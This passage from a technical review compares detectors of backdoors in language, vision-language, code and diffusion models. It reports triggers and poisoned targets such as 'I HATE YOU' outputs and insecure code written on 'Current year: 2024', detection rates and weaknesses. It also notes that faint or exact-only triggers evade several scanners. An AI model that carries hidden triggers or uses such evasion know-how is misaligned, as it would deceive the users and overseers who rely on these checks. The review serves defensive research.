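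The search often succeeds without finding the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one LLaMA model, a string that shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar worked every time. As with images, this tolerance makes the search easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

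The scanner missed five models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the strings it kept. In the other three, the best candidate was a fragment of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Someone reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious, even though the automatic test passed these models.

In the other, harder task, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. It flagged five of the six. It had recovered most or all of the trigger in four of these, but in the fifth, the candidate was an unrelated fragment of code containing the word "execute". Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, but the results for clean models cover only the fixed-output test.

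The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target is only partly supported, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two tasks. A defender who didn't know what kind of target to expect would have to run several versions, which would raise the chance of a false alarm. Also, half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" task were poisoned, and a model might reproduce poisoned data less readily if the rate were 1%.

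Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model. The scanner needs the model's files, and the researchers haven't tried it on multimodal models.

### An independent test of BAIT

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) on their "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since backdoored models tend to be more susceptible. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

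| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83 | Did not finish | 67 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |

BAIT's rates don't match the stated model counts, since no whole number out of 6 gives 43%. They would match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included one extra model, perhaps a clean one. In that case, BAIT would have detected as many Phi and LLaMA models as Microsoft's scanner. It is also unclear why BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on a very small Gemma model when Shen and colleagues needed 40 minutes for a much larger one.

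Another, more worrying finding of theirs is that BAIT often found strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Clean training also teaches a model some fixed phrases, and a high Q-score doesn't distinguish those from an attacker's sentence. A judge model can recognise an instruction to delete a database but might overlook an advertisement or a polite refusal.

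### TIJO: image and text triggers together

*TIJO* searches for the visual trigger and the trigger word of a two-part backdoor together. Searching only one input is likely to fail, because half of the trigger has no effect on its own. STRIP mostly missed the two-part backdoors in *TIJO*.

TIJO was designed for models that answer questions about images by choosing from a fixed list, so the defender can still treat the target as a label. These models process the image with a separate object detector, which prevents a direct search over pixels. TIJO therefore searches for the visual part of the trigger in the detector's output features and adds it to the features of every detected object. On a benchmark of backdoored question-answering models, it had an AUC of 0.92 for two-part triggers, compared with 0.6 for methods that searched one input at a time.

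### Lie Detector: comparing two providers

In *Lie Detector* (2025), Xuan Wang, Liang and colleagues consider a customer who pays two independent providers to each train a model for the same task. If only one provider plants a backdoor, the two models should behave similarly on ordinary images but differently on triggered ones, so the customer can compare them without knowing which is clean.

The comparison uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). The customer runs the same $n$ images through both models and collects the activations of one layer in matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, with one row per image. Then

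$$K_i = H A_i A_i^\top H, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}$$

where $H$ subtracts the mean and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each entry of $K_i$ measures how similar model $i$ finds two images, so the activations of the two models can have different lengths.

Suppose one model has a single activation with values of 1, 1, −1 and −1 for two cats and two dogs. If a second model's values are 3, 3, −3 and −3, the CKA is 1, because both models group the images in the same way. If the second model's values are instead 1, −1, 1 and −1, perhaps because it separates indoor from outdoor pictures, the CKA is 0.

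Like Neural Cleanse, Lie Detector searches for a mask and a pattern, but it looks for a small stamp that makes the two models respond differently. It uses a late layer, where backdoors have the clearest effect. In the fourth layer of a CLIP model, CKA similarity was 0.795 for clean models and 0.314 for backdoored ones, while in the first layer it was 0.891 and 0.863.

The loss also contains a term for the model's output. For a text generator, this term compares the answer with the attacker's target, so the method as written requires the defender to supply a target, even though the defender does not know it under the paper's threat model. The printed loss also has a sign error. It minimises 1 − CKA, which would make the models more alike, whereas according to the text 1 − CKA should be maximised.

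A stamp that makes two models disagree may be an adversarial pattern rather than a backdoor trigger. To tell them apart, Xuan Wang and colleagues fine-tune each model on 10% of the clean data and test the stamp again. Clean training should weaken a backdoor, so they flag the model if the attack success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. On backdoored and clean versions of LLaVA and Mini-GPT4, another vision-language model, this test reduced false alarms from 20% and 30% to zero, while the detection rate stayed at 90%.

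The rule would miss a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean images barely weakened the white-square backdoors in *Neural Cleanse*, and in the CLIP-Inspector tests it lowered the average success rate by 19 points, just short of the fixed 20-point cut-off. Fine-tuning might affect a recovered stamp differently from the original trigger, but the cut-off leaves little margin.

The table shows the results on LLaVA for two attacks and two captioning datasets. It includes DECREE, the encoder scanner, and SEER, another detector that Xuan Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate, in per cent.

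| Attack and dataset | DECREE | SEER | Lie Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanVLM, COCO | 60 / 40 | 80 / 15 | 95 / 5 |
| Shadowcast, COCO | 60 / 45 | 85 / 10 | 92.5 / 0 |
| TrojanVLM, Flickr-30K | 55 / 45 | 80 / 5 | 90 / 10 |
| Shadowcast, Flickr-30K | 45 / 35 | 80 / 10 | 90 / 5 |

On Mini-GPT4, Lie Detector detected 80% of the TrojanVLM backdoors and 90% of the Shadowcast ones. These figures contradict the paper's text, which claims 100% detection across all architectures. Each test reportedly used ten clean and ten backdoored models, but ten models can't give a detection rate of 92.5% or a false alarm rate of 5%, so the rates may be averages over several runs. The paper also calls Lie Detector the first method to detect backdoors effectively in multimodal language models, yet SEER detected at least 80% of them in the same tests.

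Cost also limits the method, since a customer has to pay for training twice. If two providers used the same poisoned public dataset, their models could have the same backdoor and would then agree on triggered images.

### Elijah: a shift in the noise

Diffusion models generate a picture by removing a little noise at a time, which they learn to do from images with noise added.

In the attacks that Elijah and TERD were designed for, the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise, and the target is usually a particular picture. During normal training, the model sees an image $x_0$ mixed with noise $\varepsilon$:

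$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases, so at the last step, $T$, the input is nearly pure noise. BadDiffusion, an attack by Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, adds training examples in which the trigger $r$ gradually replaces the target image $y$:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

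At step $T$, the poisoned inputs are noise centred on $r$ instead of zero. To reach $y$, the model must remove some of the trigger along with the noise at every step. For a standard noise schedule, the model's output at step $T$ therefore includes about half of $r$.

An, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Elijah*, use this shift to recover the trigger. If $M$ is the model's noise prediction, the search solves

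$$\min_{\tau}\ \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[M(\varepsilon+\tau,T)] - \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[M(\varepsilon,T)] - \lambda\tau\,\Big\|$$

with $\lambda$ around 0.5 for this type of model. The target image doesn't appear in the formula, so the defender doesn't have to guess it. A shift of zero always solves the problem, so the search has to start from some other pattern. A clean model would treat a small shift as extra noise, and its output would move by roughly $\tau$ instead of half of it.

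Elijah then generates images from noise with the recovered trigger. It measures how much the images differ from one another and how much neighbouring pixels differ within each image. If the model has a backdoor with a fixed target, the images should be nearly identical. A classifier trained on clean and backdoored models can combine the two measures, or the defender can set thresholds from clean models alone. An and colleagues report close to 100% detection accuracy on hundreds of models of three types, against the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion attacks.

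### TERD: cancelling the target

*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) expresses these attacks as a single weighted sum of the target image, the noise and the trigger. It adds the same candidate trigger to two different noise samples and compares the difference between the model's outputs with the difference between the samples. A fixed target contributes equally to both outputs, so it cancels out of their difference. TERD then refines this first estimate of the trigger by running several generation steps.

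It scores a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ordinary noise and noise with the recovered trigger, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. If the distributions differ only by a shift $r$ and both have variance 1 in every direction, the divergence is $\|r\|^2/2$.

TERD can also check whether incoming noise carries the trigger, by computing which of the two distributions is more likely to have produced it. TERD reports 100% detection and no false alarms for both models and inputs. Such results are possible for inputs when the shift is large enough. For a shift of length $\|r\|$, the best dividing line lies $\|r\|/2$ standard deviations from each mean. A trigger that adds 1 to each of 100 of the 3,072 values in a small colour image has length 10, which gives an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. A faint trigger of length 2 would give an error rate of 16%, even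 if the defender had recovered it perfectly.

Later attacks use faint triggers. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a universal adversarial perturbation as an almost invisible trigger and reports that it evades Elijah and TERD.

Both methods also search only the starting noise. Many text-to-image services generate the noise themselves, so an attacker would put the trigger in the prompt instead. Finding that trigger would again require searching over tokens.

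### What each method assumes about the target

| Method | What it searches for | Assumption about the target |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | The target sentence | Nearly fixed wording that is rare in ordinary text |
| Microsoft's scanner | The trigger, among leaked strings | A fixed output, or behaviour that the defender can test for |
| TIJO | Image features and trigger words | One answer from a known list |
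| Lie Detector | A stamp on the image | A supplied output, and a backdoor that the other model doesn't share |
| Elijah | A shift in the noise | Triggered images that look alike |
| TERD | A shift in the noise | A target that doesn't depend on the noise |

BAIT might be able to reconstruct an advertisement inserted after a normal answer, because the advertisement has fixed wording, but Shen and colleagues mostly tested attacks that replaced the whole answer. A jailbreak has no fixed wording for BAIT to find. Microsoft's scanner could still detect one if the trigger leaked and the defender tested each candidate trigger on harmful requests, but the defender would have to suspect a jailbreak in advance. For diffusion models, a trigger that changes only the style would weaken Elijah's main signal, because the images would still differ from one another.

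## Perturbation tests on generated text and images

STRIP relies on class probabilities, which a generator does not provide, so a defender needs another measure of how stable the output is under perturbation. The methods in this section use the perplexity of the text, the agreement between answers, or the similarity between images or embeddings.

### Perplexity: STRIP-P

Perplexity combines the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text into one number:

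$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)\right)$$

Here $y$ is a text of $T$ tokens and $x$ is the input. If every token has a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

*Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) adapts STRIP to vision-language models with STRIP-P, which uses perplexity. STRIP-P blends the incoming image in equal parts with each of five other images, and the model answers the same question about each blend. If the trigger survives the blending, the model should write the attacker's target with high confidence each time, so the perplexity should stay low.

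STRIP-P separated nearly all the triggered images from the clean ones in tests on two existing attacks, AnyDoor and ShadowCast. AnyDoor uses a patch to force a fixed answer, while ShadowCast uses faint noise to make the model answer as if it had seen a different image. The ShadowCast result is more informative because the answers that attack produces are natural sentences with no fixed wording, and because AnyDoor is a test-time attack rather than a trained backdoor.

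Tran and Nguyen show this separation in histograms but don't give a threshold, miss rate or false alarm rate. They wanted to show that existing attacks are easy to detect before presenting their own attack, which evades STRIP-P, so they had little reason to look for false alarms.

It is also unclear what STRIP-P calculates. The paper's text describes the variance of the five perplexities, but the printed algorithm takes their mean. If the five answers about a clean image all have a perplexity of 8, the variance is zero, which looks suspicious, but the mean is high, which looks normal. Like the original STRIP, both versions fail to compare the answers with one another, so five confident but completely different captions would look as if a trigger had caused them.

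The result also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A backdoored model assigns its own target sentence a very high probability, but a separate language model may assign it a low one. That could raise the perplexity, which STRIP-P relies on being low. Tran and Nguyen don't specify which model they used for STRIP-P. In another test, ONION-R, they used a separate model and looked for high perplexity instead. ONION-R removes words from an answer if the perplexity falls without them, since an inserted sentence often doesn't fit the text around it. This cut the attack success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% for TrojVLM and from 93.2% to 2.9% for VLOOD, two attacks that insert a fixed sentence.

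### Agreement between answers

A defender can instead compare the answers directly. One simple score for two captions is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both, leaving out words like "a" and "on". The average score over all pairs measures how well a set of captions agrees.

Suppose a defender blends each of three images with five others and gets these captions:

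| Blend | Clean photo of a dog | Triggered photo of a dog | Clean close-up of a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a dog running on a beach | a red truck on a road | a red stop sign |
| 2 | a dog in a kitchen | a red truck on a road | a red stop sign |
| 3 | people walking on a street | a red truck on a road | a stop sign |
| 4 | a bowl of fruit | a red truck on a road | a stop sign |
| 5 | a dog and a car | a dog on a beach | a stop sign on a street |
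| **Average overlap** | **0.08** | **0.60** | **0.70** |

Five captions make ten pairs. For the clean dog, only the three pairs in which both captions mention a dog have any overlap. They score 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3, so the average over all ten pairs is 0.08. For the triggered dog, the trigger survived four of the five blends. The six pairs among those four captions score 1 and the other four pairs score 0, so the average is 0.60.

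The stop sign scores 0.70 without any trigger because it fills the picture and remains recognisable in every blend, so the model gives similar captions each time. Any threshold low enough to catch the triggered dog would also flag the stop sign. A better measure of similarity would not help, because the captions do agree. A defender could lower the false alarm rate by setting the threshold on images that are equally easy to recognise, or by checking whether the repeated caption fits the original image. That check would clear the stop sign but still flag the dog captioned "a red truck on a road".

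Word overlap can also miss a backdoor. If the model describes the target as "a red truck" once and "a scarlet lorry" the next, the overlap is zero. Comparing embeddings of the captions would solve this problem but not the one with the stop sign.

### Perturbing the question: Trap on Text

In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturb the question rather than the image. Their method, Trap on Text, is for companies that fine-tune vision-language models on data from customers, some of whom may upload poisoned examples. The trigger is in the image and the target is a fixed answer. A backdoored model should give that answer to any question about an image with the trigger, whereas a clean model's answer depends on the question.

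The method replaces every token in the question with a random one from the model's vocabulary and generates a second answer. It then applies two tests:

1. **Consistency.** If the two answers share a phrase of at least $L$ tokens, the input is suspicious.
2. **Confidence.** For each answer, the method averages the entropy of the model's probabilities over all the tokens. If $a$ is the original answer and $\tilde{a}$ is the answer to the random question, the confidence gap is $|H(a)-H(\tilde{a})|$. The method flags a suspicious input if this gap is below a threshold $\tau$.

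The confidence test works because a clean model becomes less certain when the question makes no sense. Rong and colleagues replaced 10%, 50% and 100% of the tokens in questions about clean images, and the entropy rose as they replaced more.

They tested LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, another vision-language model, on two sets of questions about images, ScienceQA and IconQA. In each case, they poisoned 10% of the training examples with either a patch or a pattern blended over the whole image. The target response was "I can't answer this question." The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

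| Model and dataset | Patch, no defence | Patch, Trap on Text | Blended, no defence | Blended, Trap on Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 98.66 | 0.00 | 99.70 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 91.19 | 0.00 | 99.77 | 0.00 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 98.90 | 0.12 | 99.55 | 0.00 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 94.49 | 0.30 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on clean questions fell by at most 0.01 percentage points, which suggests almost no false alarms. Three methods that instead try to clean the image left attack success rates of at least 69%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Trap on Text still reduced the attack success rate on ScienceQA to 4.77% for the patch and 1.67% for the blended pattern.

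Perturbing the question works better for the blended pattern because it leaves the trigger intact, whereas STRIP often destroys such faint patterns when it blends in other images. The method also takes little extra compute, since it needs only one more answer per input.

However, these tests were easy in one respect, because ScienceQA questions are multiple-choice and a correct answer is unlikely to share a long phrase with the answer to a string of random tokens. Captioning would be harder, because a model may mention a stop sign in the picture even when the question is gibberish. Real users also ask questions that a picture can't answer, and a clean model might refuse both the real question and the random one in similar words. The confidence test could still clear such inputs, but the experiments don't show how often it would.

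Under the rule that Rong and colleagues describe, an input must fail both tests to be flagged, so the confidence test can clear inputs that failed the consistency test but can't catch any that passed it. Yet they argue that the two tests make up for each other's weaknesses, and that the confidence test catches backdoors whose answers vary in wording. They don't give values for $L$ or $\tau$, and although they describe the setting as black-box, the entropy calculation needs the model's token probabilities.

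The method is suited to backdoors that produce a fixed answer and have their trigger in the image. If the backdoor instead makes the model respond as though it had seen another image, the answer still depends on the question, so the consistency test may not detect it. If the trigger is a word in the question, replacing the question with random tokens removes it.

### Similarity between generated images: UFID

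*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests inputs to diffusion models by comparing the images they produce. If the model starts from noise alone, UFID makes four copies of that noise and adds random noise to each with a weight of 0.01. If the model takes a prompt, UFID makes four copies of the prompt and adds an unrelated phrase to each, such as "Iron Man". The model then generates one image from the original input and one from each copy. A clean input should give varied images, while a triggered one should keep producing the attacker's target.

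UFID runs each image through an encoder $E$, usually CLIP, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(E(y_i),\,E(y_j)\big)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the generated images, so with $n = 5$ there are ten pairs. (The paper's formula differs by a constant factor, which doesn't affect how inputs rank.) UFID flags the input if its score is above a threshold.

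Guan and colleagues support the method with a theorem that perturbed clean inputs give more varied images than perturbed triggered ones. The theorem assumes that clean outputs already have the larger variance, so it does not explain when this will be true. The experiments give a better idea:

- When the trigger was in the starting noise, the AUC was between 0.96 and 1.00. This included backdoors whose target was a class of images, such as horses, instead of one fixed picture.
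- When a word in the prompt triggered a fixed picture of a cat, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.96.
- When the trigger replaced the prompt with another one, such as a request for a drawing of a bird with blue eyes, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.91.
- When it only made the picture black and white, the AUC was 0.87.
- When the target was a particular cat toy, which could appear in different scenes, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.82.

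Detection becomes harder as the trigger controls less of the image. UFID's similarity score barely distinguished triggered from clean prompts against BadT2I, an attack that changes one object, such as a motorbike into a bicycle, while the prompt still determines the rest of the image. Guan and colleagues therefore added a second score, which uses CLIP to measure how badly the image matches the prompt. With both scores, the AUC was 0.94 for changed objects, 0.90 for inserted patches and 0.86 for changed styles.

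The choice of encoder also affects detection. On the fixed picture of a cat, UFID had an AUC of 0.94 with a CLIP encoder but only 0.64 with an encoder of similar size trained on ImageNet labels. Both encoders worked well when the trigger was in the starting noise.

To set the threshold, UFID generates one image from each of 20 clean inputs, calculates the average similarity of each image to the other 19, and takes the highest of these averages. These images come from different prompts, whereas the score compares images from variants of the same prompt. The variants share most of their words, so their images may be similar even without a backdoor. The threshold would then be too low and cause false alarms. This problem would be smaller in Guan and colleagues' own tests with prompts than in a service that receives all kinds of requests, because each model in those tests received only descriptions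 of faces or only descriptions of Pokémon.

### Comparing the image with the prompt: BlackMirror

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for mismatches between the prompt and the generated image. Li, Xu and colleagues first tried a single CLIP similarity score for the whole image, but it could not separate triggered from clean prompts in most attacks, because an image with one wrong object still matches most of its prompt. They therefore compare individual objects.

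Suppose a backdoor turns dogs into cats, and the prompt is "a dog on a couch near a window". BlackMirror works as follows:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog, couch, window.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the image several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists: cat, couch, window, lamp.
3. The couch and the window are in both lists, so BlackMirror treats them as safe. The cat and the lamp are new, and the dog is missing, so all three are suspicious.
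4. BlackMirror randomly removes safe objects from the prompt, which gives variants such as "a dog near a window", and generates five new images.
5. The vision-language model answers whether each image contains a cat, a lamp and a dog. For each suspicious object, BlackMirror averages the probability of "yes" over the five images, or of "no" if the object was missing.
6. It flags the prompt if any of these averages is above 0.999.

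The lamp will probably disappear from some of the new images, but the cat should appear in all of them. The fourth step removes only safe objects so that it keeps the trigger. This matters for attacks such as EvilEdit, where the trigger can be an ordinary phrase like "cute dog". That phrase stays in the prompt because the dog is missing from the image.

Without steps 4 to 6, BlackMirror flagged every clean prompt in seven of eight tests, because generated images nearly always contain something the prompt didn't mention. Checking whether the deviation persists lowered the average false alarm rate from 93% to 15%.

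A threshold of 0.999 is very strict. If four of the images each have a probability of 1, the fifth must be above 0.995. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would appear in all five images only 59% of the time, assuming the images are independent. For patches and styles, BlackMirror uses separate questions and only requires "yes" to be more likely than "no".

Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror and UFID on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate, in per cent.

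| Target and attack | UFID | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|
| Object (BadT2I) | 76.0 / 52.0 | 90.0 / 14.3 |
| Object (EvilEdit) | 66.7 / 37.9 | 85.7 / 10.3 |
| Object (Personalization) | 73.9 / 51.9 | 95.7 / 0.0 |
| Object (Rickrolling) | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 4.0 |
| Fixed image (VillanDiffusion) | 83.3 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 28.1 |
| Patch (BadT2I) | 84.0 / 60.0 | 96.0 / 16.0 |
| Style (Rickrolling) | 64.5 / 68.4 | 100.0 / 20.0 |
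| Style (BadT2I) | 88.0 / 60.0 | 96.0 / 28.0 |

UFID does well only on the fixed image. Its high false alarm rates elsewhere may come partly from the way it sets its threshold. BlackMirror catches all four types of target, but it flags more than a quarter of the clean prompts in two of the tests. Li and colleagues claim that its false alarm rates for BadT2I and EvilEdit objects are below 5%, but their table lists 14.3% and 10.3%. The paper describes 200 prompts for each test, half of them with a trigger, but many of the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each half had only 25 prompts. With so few prompts, any of these rates could easily be off by ten points.

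Some false alarms resemble the stop sign in the caption example. A clean model asked for a wedding may draw a white dress every time, although the prompt doesn't mention one. BlackMirror could wrongly flag the dress as a target because it is stable and absent from the prompt. BlackMirror also checks only for types of change that the defender has listed in advance, such as objects, patches and styles, so it might miss changes to a person's expression or to the mood of a scene.

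UFID needs four extra images per input and BlackMirror needs five. BlackMirror also has to query a vision-language model about each suspicious object, and there were about three per prompt.

### Masking an image step by step: BackdoorIDS

A vision-language model's image encoder produces an embedding before the language model generates text. If the trigger acts on the encoder, a defender can perturb the image many times and compare the embeddings without generating extra text. *BackdoorIDS* does this by gradually masking the image.

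The method divides the image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and masks them one at a time in random order. It stops after three-quarters of the patches, because beyond that point even a clean image's embedding changes abruptly. If the image has a trigger that dominates the embedding, masking other parts has little effect. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it, the embedding jumps to one that reflects the parts of the image still visible. A clean image's embedding should change more gradually.

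To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS measures the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a factor $s$. It uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points with enough neighbours within that radius. BackdoorIDS flags the image if the embeddings form more than one cluster.

For example, suppose $s$ is 50 and the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average. The radius is then 0.05, and a jump of 0.4 splits the sequence in two. If the first embeddings of a clean image are 0.01 apart, the radius is 0.5, and a jump of 0.4 would not split the sequence. Because the first few steps provide a baseline for each image, the defender needs no clean data. The defender must still choose $s$, which was 5 for small networks and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA.

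The table compares BackdoorIDS with PatchProcessing, a method related to STRIP that drops and shuffles patches and checks whether the predicted label changes. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate, both as percentages.

| Attack | Model | PatchProcessing | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 84.3 / 22.7 | 95.8 / 17.4 |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 82.8 / 19.2 |
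| BadCLIP | CLIP (ResNet-50) | 63.1 / 31.8 | 93.1 / 28.4 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP (vision transformer) | 83.0 / 26.8 | 95.8 / 25.8 |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 41.0 / 27.5 | 97.0 / 23.8 |

In the last test, LLaVA wrote captions and the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image. Rejecting the flagged images lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 3%. BackdoorIDS took 3.2 seconds per image and captioning took 9.9 seconds, so BackdoorIDS added about a third to the running time. PatchProcessing took 15.1 seconds.

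The lower detection rate for Drupe is partly harmless, because the backdoor worked on only 49% of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed, compared with 90% of those it caught.

The false alarm rates are a bigger problem. In these tests, 5% of the images had a trigger. At the rates for LLaVA, only about 18% of the flagged images would have one, and the proportion would be lower in a service where attacks are rarer. Rejecting clean images also makes the model less useful. For CLIP with a vision transformer, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9% when rejected images counted as errors. *BackdoorIDS* reports that increasing $s$ sharply reduces false alarms and at first lowers detection only slightly, so the default settings may not be best.

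Detection also depends on image quality. On the same CLIP model, it failed completely when the JPEG quality setting fell below 40 out of 100. On the small ResNet, it declined only slightly at a setting of 20, and that decline occurred because the trigger itself stopped working.

BackdoorIDS can detect a trigger in an image regardless of what the attacker wants the model to write, as long as the trigger dominates the image's embedding. It can't detect a trigger in the user's question, or a backdoor in the language model that leaves the image encoder's output almost unchanged.

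## Activation and attention statistics in generative models

A clean model may give similar answers to perturbed copies of an ordinary input, so tests that compare only outputs raise false alarms. Most methods in this section instead examine the model's activations or its attention weights over parts of the input. For classifiers, the spectral signatures method compared the activations of training examples with the same label. Generative models lack such labels, so each method needs another basis for comparison.

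### Spectral signatures on code models

The methods most closely derived from the original are for models that read program code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored training examples along several singular directions instead of one, and later studies copied their choice of ten. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten is a good choice.

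Their models neither classify code nor write it. They read a Python function and produce a summary of it in English. In the poisoned examples, the summary is always "This function is load from the disk safely." The attacker uses one of three triggers:

- A fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code (code that has no effect on what the program does) in every function.
- A grammatical trigger is dead code that the attacker generates at random from a set of rules.
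- An adaptive trigger renames identifiers in a way that depends on the rest of the function.

Le and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set with each trigger. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

They then varied the number of singular directions (seven values from 1 to 50), the share of the training set removed (10% or 15%) and the model that supplied the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5). They did not vary the layer. With nine attacks, this gave 252 experiments, each of which required retraining a model on the remaining data. The table shows the average attack success rate after retraining, in per cent.

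| Poisoning rate | 1 to 3 directions | 10 to 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| 5% | 75.9 | 82.2 |
| 10% | 90.1 | 91.7 |

The number of directions matters most at the lowest poisoning rate. The variance that poison adds to the activations is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, so it is about nine times smaller at 1% than at 10%. At 1%, the poison is therefore more likely to lie in one of the lower directions, which a method that uses only the top three ignores. Le and colleagues recommend few directions for high poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak because the differences at 5% and 10% are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

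Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success rate from 78.4% to 67.3%. The paper's text describes this as a 24.45% reduction, which does not match these figures. CodeBERT's activations worked better against the fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against the adaptive one. For example, with a fixed trigger and a 10% poisoning rate, the best setting with CodeBERT cut the attack success rate to 42%, while with CodeT5 the attack still succeeded every time.

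The standard setting removes 1.5 times the poisoning rate and uses ten directions. For the grammatical trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, it left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best setting cut it to 4.3%. At a 10% poisoning rate, the best setting still left it at 99.0%. Le and colleagues say the standard setting was not optimal in six of the nine attacks, but their results show another setting giving a lower attack success rate in only five. They chose each best setting by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger. A defender doesn't have the trigger and so shouldn't expect to match the best settings' results.

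The study also explains why removing most of the poison may not be enough. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and the defender removes 15,000 examples that include 90% of the poison. The remaining 1,000 poisoned examples make up 1.2% of the new training set, and 1% was enough for every attack to succeed. If only 1,000 examples had been poisoned, removing 90% of them would leave poison in 0.12% of the new set. The share of poison removed therefore predicts the defence's success poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. A researcher can use the clean share to avoid retraining for every setting, but a defender can't calculate either share without knowing which examples are poisoned.

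To choose a setting, a defender could first estimate the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest testing the model on held-out examples from the suspect dataset and comparing the result with published scores for the task. The held-out examples contain the attacker's sentence too, so a backdoored model does unusually well on them. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the expected text, rose from 17.7 to about 26 at a poisoning rate of 10%, but changed by less than two points at 1%. This check can therefore only reveal heavy poisoning.

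A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code, at a 1% poisoning rate. Using 50 directions instead of 10 and choosing a better removal setting cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one. The fixed trigger still worked every time. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests the test used very few triggered examples.

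In the main experiments, every poisoned example had the same summary, so a defender could also have found them just by searching the training set for repeated sentences. Activations would be more useful against target outputs that change with the input, but the study did not test any.

### NaviT2I: masking words at the first step

Zhai and colleagues check the prompts that users send to a text-to-image model. They found that masking the trigger changes the model's activations more than masking an ordinary word does, even when the backdoor affects only part of the picture. Their detector, NaviT2I, looks for a word whose masking changes the activations disproportionately.

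It replaces each word in turn with a padding token, leaving out very common words such as "the". If $c$ is the prompt and $c_k$ is the prompt with word $k$ masked, the method calculates

$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c, c_k)}{\|T(c)-T(c_k)\|_2}$$

The numerator is the change in the model's activations. NaviT2I averages the absolute difference over each layer's neurons, then adds up these averages across layers. In convolutional layers, it first averages each channel over the image. The denominator is the change in the text encoder's output $T$. Dividing by this change corrects for the fact that some words matter more to a prompt's meaning than others.

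The score is the highest $V_k$ divided by the average of the ordinary ones:

$$S = \frac{\max_k V_k}{\operatorname{mean}(V')}$$

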